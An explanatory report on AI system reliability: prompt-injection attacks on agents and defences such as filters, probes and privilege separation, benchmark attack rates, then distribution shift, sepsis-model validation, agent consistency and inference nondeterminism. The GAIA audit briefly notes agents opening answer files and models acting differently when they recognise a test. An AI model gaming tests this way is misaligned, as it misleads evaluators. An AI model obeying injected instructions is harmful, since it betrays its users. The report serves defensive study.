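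This result is suggestive, but it doesn't establish a general rule that more attacks make a worse defence. He and colleagues tried two models and two ways of training. PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four combinations, but the difference was only one or two tasks out of 40 except in the combination shown in the table. The study does undermine the assumption that an attacker's success rate, or the number of attacks it collects, measures its value to the defender. He and colleagues' method gives the attacking model an extra reward for strategies that the collection doesn't already explain. Combined with a new training procedure, it reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks to between 0 and 10 per cent on the three models they tested this way.

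Making an agent more robust can also make it less useful. An agent that refuses every task, for example, cannot be hijacked. In the same study, training the larger model, Llama-8B, to copy prerecorded good behaviour made it more robust than reinforcement learning did, but its success rate on tasks with no attack present fell from 40 per cent to about 16 per cent. A report of a lower attack success rate is therefore incomplete without the agent's success rate when it is not under attack.

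When training works, it makes attacks more expensive. *SecPO* (2026) describes a training method that cut the success of adaptive attacks about tenfold. Among the attacks that still worked, the mean number of queries rose from 109 to 227 and the mean cost from $5.92 to $34.90. These means leave out money spent on failed attacks, so each success costs more than they suggest. In terms of Dalvi and colleagues' game, $34.90 is enough to stop an attacker who expects to earn $10 per victim, but not one who wants a company's customer records or one who can use the same text on a thousand agents.

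### Filters

A filter is a separate check on what goes into or comes out of a model. Some filters are learned classifiers that estimate whether a passage contains an injection. Others are fixed rules in ordinary code, such as a ban on sending any message that contains a password. Developers like filters because they can add them without retraining the model.

A learned filter makes errors that an attacker can look for. Nasr and colleagues gave their search attack the filter's verdict and confidence score after each attempt, and the attack found text that both passed the filter and misled the agent. Many of the successful passages looked like routine office notices, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate mail.

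Suppose an agent reads a million documents, 100 of which contain injections. A filter that catches 95 per cent of the injections and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other documents will raise 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. A person who checks every flagged document will find about one injection per hundred documents and may well stop looking carefully.

Filters still reduce harm. Anthropic uses filters it calls probes to check the results of an agent's tool calls for injected instructions before the model acts on them. In coding tasks with a strong adaptive attacker, the probes cut the success rate per attempt on Fable 5.1 from 57 to 13 per cent. However, they did little against an attacker who could keep trying. With 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without probes.

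Stacking filters reduces missed attacks by less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. Two filters that each miss 10 per cent of attacks will together miss 1 per cent if their errors are independent, but they can miss as much as 10 per cent if the same innocent-looking text gets past both. Nasr and colleagues' attacks still worked against several filters combined.

Rules in ordinary code apply however persuasive an attacker's message is. Deep and colleagues tested nine configurations, including one with a rule that blocked any reply containing a piece of the secret instructions. That configuration had no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks. Another, which combined the rule with all the other defences, also had none, but the other seven all leaked something. They therefore concluded that security boundaries belong in application code and not in the model.

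The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. The output filter and the program that scores leaks both look for exact text, so a reply that spelled a secret backwards would pass the filter and also go uncounted. The result of zero leaks is therefore partly due to the scoring method. The combined defences without the output filter also did better than the summary suggests. They leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but the worst leak scored 0.1, below the 0.3 given for revealing even one secret. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells tools for checking such defences.

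The rule's task was also easy, because the programmer knew exactly which strings must not get out. No list of forbidden strings can enforce "don't send this customer's medical history to the wrong person". When a secret is a fixed string, such as a database password, it is better to keep it out of the model's input and have ordinary code use it for the model.

### Separating data from instructions and limiting actions

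Prompt injection would mostly fail if models could reliably tell instructions from data. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) trains models to treat text as an instruction only when it lies inside a specially marked block. After this training, injections that arrived through outside data failed 84.6 per cent of the time on a small model, up from 2.8 per cent, and 79.8 per cent of the time on a larger one, up from 0.7 per cent. The models resisted attacks by the user only 32 to 37 per cent of the time. The difference makes sense because a user's words belong in the instruction block, so the markers can't separate a user's attack from a legitimate instruction.

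That is a large gain, but the separation is still learned, and between 15 and 20 per cent of the injections got through. An alternative is to accept that the model will sometimes follow the wrong text, and to limit the harm this can cause. Security engineers call this privilege separation, which means giving each part of a system only the permissions its job requires.

Software around the agent can remove any one of the three conditions for stealing data: untrusted text, private data and a way to send it out. For example, it can block an assistant that summarises email from sending messages or opening web addresses, so a planted request to forward the inbox fails. For an agent that issues refunds, it can set a limit per refund and per day and require a person to approve anything larger. These limits hold whatever the model outputs, provided the code that enforces them is sound and the model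 can't change it.

A more elaborate design uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a fixed plan, for example to find the invoice from a given supplier, read the amount and enter it in the accounts. The other, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns a single number. Text planted in the invoice can make the number wrong, but it can't add a step to the plan. The design is less useful for open-ended work. If the user asks an agent to deal with whatever is in the inbox, the plan has to depend on the untrusted text, so planted text can change the plan.

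Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences, but none of these limits what an agent may do, so their results are not evidence against privilege separation. Companies already use weaker versions of it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, now has a default setting called auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, added a label that warns users before risky steps such as opening an external link, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026). Both safeguards can fail, because the classifier is a learned model that can misjudge an action, and a person who sees many warnings may approve risky steps out of habit.

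### How current models perform

Gray Swan, a security company, runs public competitions in which people attack AI agents, and turns the best entries into a benchmark. The version Anthropic reported in September 2026 has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. The table also includes results from the smaller July version, where available. The last column shows the result of applying the repeated-attempts formula to the single-attempt rate.

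| Model and version | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, September | 0.4% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5, September | 0.6% | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

For most of these models, 15 attempts succeed less often than the formula predicts, probably because successes are concentrated in certain scenarios. Suppose an attempt succeeds 14 per cent of the time in 22 per cent of scenarios and never in the rest. One attempt then succeeds 3.1 per cent of the time overall, and 15 attempts succeed in 19.7 per cent of scenarios, which is close to the result for GPT-5.6 Sol. The total is lower than the formula predicts because extra attempts on the resistant scenarios add nothing. Developers can look for what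 the weak scenarios have in common, but a customer whose own use resembles them faces a higher risk than the overall rate suggests.

Fable 5.1 shows no such gap, but it failed in only 5 of 7,124 runs, too few to tell whether its failures cluster. The prediction in the table uses this unrounded rate. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded against most models from other companies between 24 and 53 per cent of the time, and against the best of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, 9.2 per cent of the time.

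The attack success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts more than doubled between July and September. Gray Swan had added 670 attacks and nine scenarios by then, and the test set-up had also changed, so the increase doesn't mean the model got worse. The benchmark still uses a fixed list of attacks, and its rates depend on which attacks are included.

Anthropic also commissions adaptive tests from Gray Swan, in which an automated attacker trains on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models and then gets 200 attempts at each scenario against the new ones. For the September report, Gray Swan built a stronger attacker by training it for longer on more varied attacks. The share of successful attempts, without probes, changed as follows:

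| Model, with extended reasoning | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% |

Opus 5 looked nearly safe at first but later failed nine times in ten on the same scenarios, so the earlier result alone would have been badly misleading.

Fable 5.1's results depend heavily on the software around the model. When a classifier flags a request as possibly involving dangerous cybersecurity work, it passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. With the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64 per cent of requests, and every successful attack came through the older model. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The safeguard against dangerous cybersecurity work had therefore increased exposure to these attacks,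 and Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. The absence of successful attacks on Fable 5.1 is weaker evidence of the model's own robustness than it appears, because the attacker had trained on earlier models and Fable 5.1 received only the requests that the classifier had not flagged.

Results for agents that operate a computer through its screen have improved a lot. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026 a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in this setting succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and that at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards. In September's test of 14 such scenarios, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts, each in a different scenario. The set-ups may differ, but the difference would have to be very large to explain the drop by itself.

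In a test of agents that use a web browser, auto mode stopped every attack on Fable 5.1 across 110 scenarios with ten attempts each. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded. Red-teamers, who attack systems to test them, had developed these attacks against an older model, so the result doesn't show how well auto mode would stop an attacker who adapts to it.

OpenAI's recent models show a similar trend. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when an attack came directly through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content. OpenAI's summary of the GPT-6 Astra system card describes that model as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no rate. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November with another round of injection tests, which Mowshowitz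 lists in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the September figures are now one release old.

### Whether injection can be prevented

Some security specialists doubt that better training will ever solve prompt injection. *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), a post on the security blog mbgsec, accepts Stuckey's comparison of prompt injection to malware but argues that more training and giant lists of bad prompts won't help. The case for this view is that an attacker can write anything, and the words alone may not reveal a planted instruction. Every learned defence that Nasr and colleagues tested failed against attackers who adapted to it.

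The measured gains are compatible with this, because they concern the effort an attacker needs to find a text that works, not whether one exists. Similarly, nobody has eliminated malware, but most people can use a computer safely because attacking a well-maintained machine now takes much more effort. The sceptical view looks too strong in predicting that training would achieve little, but its warning against relying on training alone holds up well, particularly since a better automated attacker could undo so much of the apparent progress on coding tasks.

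Deep and colleagues go further and place security in the system around the model. This is often a better use of effort than making the model more robust. Suppose an agent can refund up to €5,000 at a time, and 1 per cent of 1,000 injected messages hijack it. If each hijacked run makes one refund, the company could lose €50,000. Limiting refunds to €50 reduces that to €500. To achieve the same reduction by making the model more robust, the developer would have to cut the hijack rate to 0.01 per cent against attackers who adapt.

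But a limit helps only when code can check some difference between the harmful action and the useful one. The attacks that still succeeded in *SecPO* often presented an unauthorised action as a necessary part of the user's task. In one group of 140, the agent also completed the real task 75 times, which gave the user little reason to suspect anything. An agent that sends confidential files to a company's outside lawyers must be able to read and send those files. Code can restrict the recipients to an approved list, but if the files must sometimes go to someone new, the model or a person who checks its work has to decide.

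## Why a test score does not carry over to live use

A system can do worse in live use than in its test, even if nobody attacks it, because live cases may follow a different distribution from the stored test cases. This is called a distribution shift. Which part of the distribution has changed determines how much damage the shift does and whether old data can help repair the damage.

### Three kinds of shift

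Let x be what the filter sees of a payment and y the truth about it, fraud or honest. The probability of any combination splits into two factors, in either of two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

P(x) is how common a kind of payment is, and P(y | x) is the chance that a payment of that kind is fraudulent. P(y) is the share of all payments that are fraudulent, or the base rate, and P(x | y) describes what fraudulent and honest payments look like.

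| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y \| x) | The company signs up foreign shops, and foreign payments are as risky as before |
| Label shift | P(y) | P(x \| y) | A leak of card numbers doubles the amount of fraud, and thieves shop as before |
| Concept shift | P(y \| x) | P(x), in the pure case | Thieves move from electronics to groceries, so the same basket of food is now riskier |

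Under covariate shift, a model that had learned P(y | x) perfectly would need no change, but real models are accurate mainly where they had plenty of data. Suppose the filter errs on 1 per cent of domestic payments and 10 per cent of foreign ones. If 5 per cent of the test set is foreign, the test error rate is 1.45 per cent. If half the live payments are foreign, the live error rate is 5.5 per cent. An engineer could have predicted this rise by reweighting the two error rates, but reweighting can't predict the error rate on a kind of payment that the test set lacks.

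Concept shift is harder to notice. Fraud is so rare that a change in what thieves buy hardly alters the overall mix of payments, so a monitor that checks only the inputs may miss it. The company finds out when cardholders dispute charges. Until then, the records it has for training the filter reflect an outdated pattern of fraud.

Real changes usually mix these types. In December, people buy more gifts, which changes P(x), and an unfamiliar delivery address becomes a weaker sign of fraud, which changes P(y | x). Faults in the serving software and shifts caused by the model itself can look similar to these changes, but they need different fixes.

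### When fraud is rarer than in the test

Label shift can make a filter's alarms far less trustworthy even if it detects fraud as well as ever. Engineers often build test sets with extra frauds, because an ordinary sample contains too few to measure anything. Suppose a filter blocks 90 per cent of frauds and 1 per cent of honest payments. Its precision is the share of blocked payments that really are fraudulent:

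Precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Here are the results per 100,000 payments:

| | Test set, 10% fraud | Live use, 0.1% fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds | 10,000 | 100 |
| Frauds blocked | 9,000 | 90 |
| Honest payments blocked | 900 | 999 |
| Precision | 90.9% | 8.3% |

Most of the filter's alarms are now false, even though the filter has not changed. To raise precision back to even 50 per cent, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to about 0.09 per cent.

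Whether 8 per cent is good enough depends on what a false alarm costs. A missed fraud costs the company €100 and a blocked honest payment costs it €5. At those costs, the filter prevents €9,000 of losses and causes €4,995, so it is still worth running. If a person had to review each alarm for €20, the filter would lose money.

The filter's scores also need correcting. Suppose it was trained on data with 10 per cent fraud and its scores are used as probabilities. A score of 0.5 then means that a payment in that data is as likely to be fraudulent as honest. In live use, the overall odds of fraud are 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 9, so the engineer should multiply each payment's odds of fraud by 9/999. After this correction, a payment that scored 0.5 has about a 0.9 per cent chance of being fraudulent. The correction is exact only if fraudulent and honest payments still look the way they did in training.

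### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better when treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released a model that recalculates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

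In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital from 2018 and 2019. They excluded scores made after a clinician had acted, and measured an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases even though it raised alerts in 18 per cent of all stays. About 12 per cent of alerts were right, so staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case. Only 183 of the sepsis patients it flagged had not received antibiotics in time.

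University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that definition by picking up signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, because the two sides had defined sepsis differently. But a hospital buys a warning system to catch sepsis that its doctors haven't yet noticed. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when another Michigan team used only data from before patients with sepsis received treatment or tests.

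In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can tune on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems after each had tuned and installed it. For comparison, they set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

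| Site | Visits with sepsis | AUC | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 4% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one, whose AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, at every site. It did nearly as well when the researchers counted only scores from before any sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. The table also shows the effect of the base rate. MetroHealth had the best AUC and a third of Oregon's false-alarm rate, but a smaller share of its alerts were right because sepsis was less than a third as common there. The threshold needed to catch 60 per cent of cases ranged from 14 to 37 on a scale of 100, so a hospital can't just copy another's setting.

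These figures leave out some of the most urgent patients. In the first hour, the model's scores are unreliable until a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour before they had one. The excluded patients made up 10 to 30 per cent of sepsis cases, depending on the site. A hospital that looks only at the AUC would not learn that the model gives no usable warning for these patients.

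The result also depends on whether researchers evaluate whole hospital stays or individual predictions. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran version 2, without local tuning, silently in the background of 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. They first scored it once per stay, using each sepsis patient's highest value in the eight hours before onset, which ignores any false alerts earlier in the stay. This gave an AUC of 0.86 and a precision of 14.5 per cent. When they checked the predictions hour by hour to see whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the precision to about 4 per cent, or 24 false alerts for every true one. They also simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do. The AUC then fell to 0.53, probably because an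 early false alert could mute a later correct one.

The four systems in the larger study dropped less, to between 0.75 and 0.85 for predictions over the next twelve hours. They had tuned the model, but the two teams also averaged over time differently, so the gap between 0.62 and these figures doesn't measure the benefit of tuning. Nurses and doctors receive alerts one at a time, so the hourly figures are a better guide to their workload.

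By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital validate the model locally. Even if the local results are good, a controlled trial is needed to find out whether the alerts save lives.

### Equal scores, different models

Shift can change a model's performance after release, and two models with the same test score, trained on the same data, can respond differently to the same shift. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, traced this difference to what they call underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data. Arbitrary details of training then determine which of these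 models it returns.

Suppose nearly every fraud in the company's records combines an odd hour with an unfamiliar delivery address. One filter might learn to rely on the hour and another on the address, and both would score the same on a test drawn from those records. In December, when honest customers send gifts to unfamiliar addresses, the filter that relies on the address would block far more of their orders than the other.

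A standard epidemic model gives a cleaner example. Let β be the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D the number of days they stay infectious. Early in an outbreak, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. This is 0.3 per day both for β = 1.3 and D = 1 and for β = 0.4 and D = 10, so no one can tell the two pairs apart from early case counts, however accurate. Yet at the peak, about 3 per cent of the population is infected at once under the first pair and about 40 per cent under the second.

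D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in neural networks by training 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. All 50 got about 75.9 per cent of ordinary test photographs right, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a copy's score on the ordinary test did not clearly predict its score on the pixelated ones. Choosing the copy with the best ordinary test score was therefore not a reliable way to get the most robust one.

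Underspecification explains only part of the failure on those images. Average accuracy fell from 75.9 to 19.7 per cent, far more than the copies differed from one another, so most of the loss was common to all of them. A larger classifier, which had first trained on a much broader set of images, scored 55.5 per cent. Better data or a better design therefore reduced the loss more than choosing the best random seed could.

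Medical systems showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. The researchers trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease caused by diabetes, then tested them on images from a type of camera not in the training data. The copies' AUCs varied more on that camera than on the ordinary test. For one pair of copies, confidence matched outcomes to almost the same degree on the four familiar cameras, but to different degrees on the new one.

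The remedy for a defect depends on whether it comes from underspecification or from the data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink surgeons draw around suspicious moles. Ink predicted cancer in its training data, so a model had to use it to get the best test score, and retraining with another seed would not have helped. If the defect comes from underspecification, some models with equally good test scores may lack it. The company can then train several copies and compare them on stress tests, which catch only the differences they are designed to check. These tests could include separate scores for each country, a set of December payments, or pairs of payments that differ only in the delivery address.

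### Agents that succeed only some of the time

An agent can get different results when it repeats the same task. Rabanser and colleagues measured this and their other dimensions of reliability on two benchmarks, using 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used 26 of its airline tasks, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database.

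Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. Where a model had a randomness setting, the researchers turned it to zero, but small differences in how servers do the arithmetic can still change the outcome. They then repeated the tasks with five rewordings of each instruction, with simulated tool failures, and with format changes such as renamed fields and different date styles. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. A language model judged whether the agent had broken rules, for example by refunding the wrong amount.

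For one task, let p be the share of runs that succeed. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. The consistency score compares the two:

Consistency = 1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. At p = 0.8 the score is only 0.36. If the runs are independent, the same agent has very different chances of succeeding once and succeeding every time:

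P(at least one success in 5 runs) = 1 − 0.2⁵ = 99.97%

P(success in all 5 runs) = 0.8⁵ = 32.8%

The first figure suits a programmer who can run an agent several times, test the results and keep one that works. The second is closer to what an airline needs from an agent that issues refunds unattended.

An agent can score high for consistency by failing reliably. On Princeton University's online dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent completed 16.7 per cent of its tasks and scored 0.80 for consistency of outcome, while one that completed 71.1 per cent scored 0.71. Using only five runs also overstates consistency, because the runs agree by luck fairly often. An agent with a true success rate of 0.8 on every task would score about 0.49 on average, and one that tossed a coin would score 0.2. An earlier version of the formula understated consistency by giving zero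 to any task on which the five runs disagreed, so the consistency figures in the first preprint are out of date.

### How the agents did

Consistency had improved little. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and their use of time and computing varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a problem.

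Most agents coped well with tool failures and changes of format, but rewording an instruction considerably reduced some agents' success rates. On the dashboard, accuracy on reworded tasks ranges from 0.76 to 0.96 of ordinary accuracy. The good results on tool failures are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem, because an error reached the agent in only about 2 per cent of calls. The test triggered a fault in 20 per cent of calls, but the published procedure then retried the call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and 70 per cent chance of recovery on successive retries.

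For predictability, the researchers separated calibration from discrimination, which is how well an agent's confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures. An agent that gives 70 per cent confidence on every task and succeeds on 70 per cent of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which results to check. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it was worse in some of the newest models. Even on τ-bench, for most models, keeping only the most confident answers worked no better than keeping a random selection.

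Recent models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from the overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare disaster.

That overall score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Its gains look small beside the rapid gains in accuracy partly because of the scale. On the dashboard, the least accurate agent has a reliability score of 0.69 and the most accurate, at 80 per cent, has 0.85. Robustness makes up a third of the score, and the least accurate agent already had 0.92 for it, so that third had little room to rise. The most accurate agent's shortfall from a perfect score is about a quarter of the least accurate agent's for accuracy and about half for reliability. Reliability still lags on this measure, but "small improvements" understates the change.

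The researchers acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that they ran each benchmark with only one set of supporting software. Their safety results depend on a language model's judgement, and others might reasonably choose different measures. Turning randomness down may also have made agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. With only 26 airline tasks, each task accounts for almost four percentage points of the score.

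The newest models in the study are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. The dashboard has no results for later models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and the same group has paused adding new models to its general ranking, Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. The study is good evidence that accuracy can rise without consistency, but it can't show whether consistency has caught up with accuracy in the current generation.

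### Errors in the test itself

All these comparisons assume that the benchmark marks answers correctly. The airline part of τ-bench originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers found that 24 contained errors such as wrong answers in the key or ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. They found much higher accuracy on the verified tasks than on the full set, and calibration improved the most of the reliability measures. An agent that solves a task and reports high confidence looks overconfident if a faulty key marks its answer wrong. Consistency and robustness didn't reliably improve, so bad marking doesn't explain those weaknesses.

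An audit of the GAIA benchmark found faults that could raise scores. Agents could open a file containing the correct answers, and many had gone straight to websites that published them. Other faults lowered scores, such as a missing software component that made agents fail every task involving an Excel spreadsheet. Princeton University has since fixed these problems. File paths had also revealed the benchmark's name to the agents, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in real work.

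## When the model in service differs from the model that was trained

Training-serving skew occurs when the software around a model computes its inputs or handles its outputs differently in service than in training. Google's engineers, in advice reproduced in leafwind's *Training-Serving Skew*, use the term more broadly to include changes in the data over time and feedback loops. Skew in the narrower sense comes from faults in code, which engineers can often remove entirely once they find them.

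### One input, two programs

Suppose the fraud filter's inputs include the number of payments on the card in the past hour. To build the training set, an analyst computes this number for millions of old payments with a database query. A query would be too slow for live decisions, so an engineer writes a program that keeps a running count. The query includes the payment under review, but the running count leaves it out. A card's fourth payment in an hour therefore has the value 4 in training and 3 in service. If the model has learned that risk rises sharply at 4, a thief can make one extra payment before the filter assigns the higher risk. The mismatch causes no error message, because 3 and 4 are both valid inputs.

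Missing values cause similar trouble. When customers have no recorded account age, the training program fills in the average, say 900 days, while the live program fills in 0. The live filter then scores these customers as if they had opened their accounts that day, and blocks many of them.

A worse mistake is to train on information that doesn't exist yet when the filter has to judge a payment. Suppose another input is the number of disputed payments on the card. If the analyst runs the query months later, the count includes any dispute about the payment under review, so nearly every fraud in the data has at least one. The model learns to rely on this input and gets a very high offline score, since the test set contains the same error. In service, nobody has disputed the payment yet, so the filter lacks the information it relied on most. To avoid this, the analyst has to compute each input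 using only the records that the live program could have read at the moment of the payment. This also prevents less obvious errors, such as using a shop's fraud rate for the whole of March to judge a payment made on 3 March.

*Data Validation for Machine Learning*, by Breck, Polyzotis and colleagues, describes a system that hundreds of product teams at Google used to check several petabytes of data a day. One team used machine learning to improve how apps collect feedback from customers. The checks found that the team's live data had more inputs than its training data, and that one input had unexpected text values in much of the training set. The serious fault was an input whose live values never appeared in training. The live program wrote the text in lower case, while the training program wrote it with internal capitals, as in "newUser". A model that treats each piece of text as a separate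 category has therefore learned nothing about "newuser". The team converted the training text to lower case, and the model's quality measurably improved, though the paper gives no figure.

### Why answers vary at zero temperature

Language models have a version of this problem in their arithmetic. At each step, a model scores every possible token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the software always takes the highest-scoring token. The same prompt should then always produce the same answer, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services don't behave this way. In the lab's demonstration, described in *The Unseen Variable*, 1,000 runs of one prompt at zero temperature produced 80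 different answers.

The difference starts with rounding. If a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 in that order, each 0.4 is lost to rounding and the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. A language model adds up very long lists of numbers, so its scores depend slightly on the order of addition.

Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the order in which the arithmetic routines add numbers depends on the batch size. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch and still depend on which batch a request joins. Users can't control which batch that is. Willison (2025) quotes the lab's conclusion that answers vary mainly because the load on the server varies. When the lab used routines that add in the same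 order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often batching changes a predicted token. They ran fixed texts through a small model one at a time, repeated this to confirm that the results were identical, and then ran the same texts in batches of 32. Out of 32,640 predictions, 62 changed. All 62 were near-ties, in which the top two scores differed by less than 0.05, and only 4.3 per cent of predictions were that close. When they compared number formats, no predictions changed with 32-bit numbers, 45 changed with the 16-bit format float16, and 320 changed with bfloat16, which is also 16-bit but keeps fewer digits.

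Rare changes add up over a long answer, and one different token can change the rest of the text. If one token in 500 changes, independently of the others, a 400-token answer has a 55 per cent chance of containing at least one change. On school-level maths problems, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8 per cent of answers differed between the two batch sizes. They then trained the model to widen the gap between its top two scores, which cut this to 38.1 per cent but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

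Fixing the order of addition makes answers repeatable without retraining, but it slows the server down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 per cent with its software, compared with 61.5 per cent in the original demonstration. That is a large slowdown for an ordinary chat service to accept, since the differences it removes mostly concern near-ties. It is easier to justify for debugging and for reinforcement learning, where small numerical differences can do much more damage.

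### When generation and training disagree

Developers usually split the reinforcement learning of a language model between two programs. One generates answers quickly, and the other computes the updates that make the tokens of rewarded answers more likely. Both load the same weights (the model's parameters), but their routines differ, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The log-probability gap for token t is

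δₜ = log π_train(aₜ | sₜ) − log π_gen(aₜ | sₜ)

where aₜ is the token, sₜ is the text before it, and π_train and π_gen are the probabilities from the training program and the generating program. A gap of zero means that they agree, and a gap of 1 means that the training program's probability is about 2.7 times as high.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that the average size of the gap was small in every batch, but a few tokens had gaps near 1. In one maths solution, the generating program continued "The problem states" with "that", but the training program gave the highest probability to a colon and a line break.

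The gap matters because the update assumes that the answers came from π_train, when they actually came from π_gen. The standard correction is importance weighting, which also has a use in estimating live performance from logged decisions. It multiplies each token's contribution to the update by the ratio

kₜ = π_train(aₜ | sₜ) / π_gen(aₜ | sₜ) = exp(δₜ)

This weighting removes the bias in the choice of each token, given the text before it, but a few tokens can then dominate the update. Suppose 9,999 tokens have a weight of 1 and one token has a weight of 1,000. That token supplies only about 9 per cent of the total weight, but it supplies 99 per cent of the sum of the squared weights, and that sum largely determines how noisy the update is. If the token appeared in a bad answer that was rewarded by chance, the model takes a large step in a poor direction.

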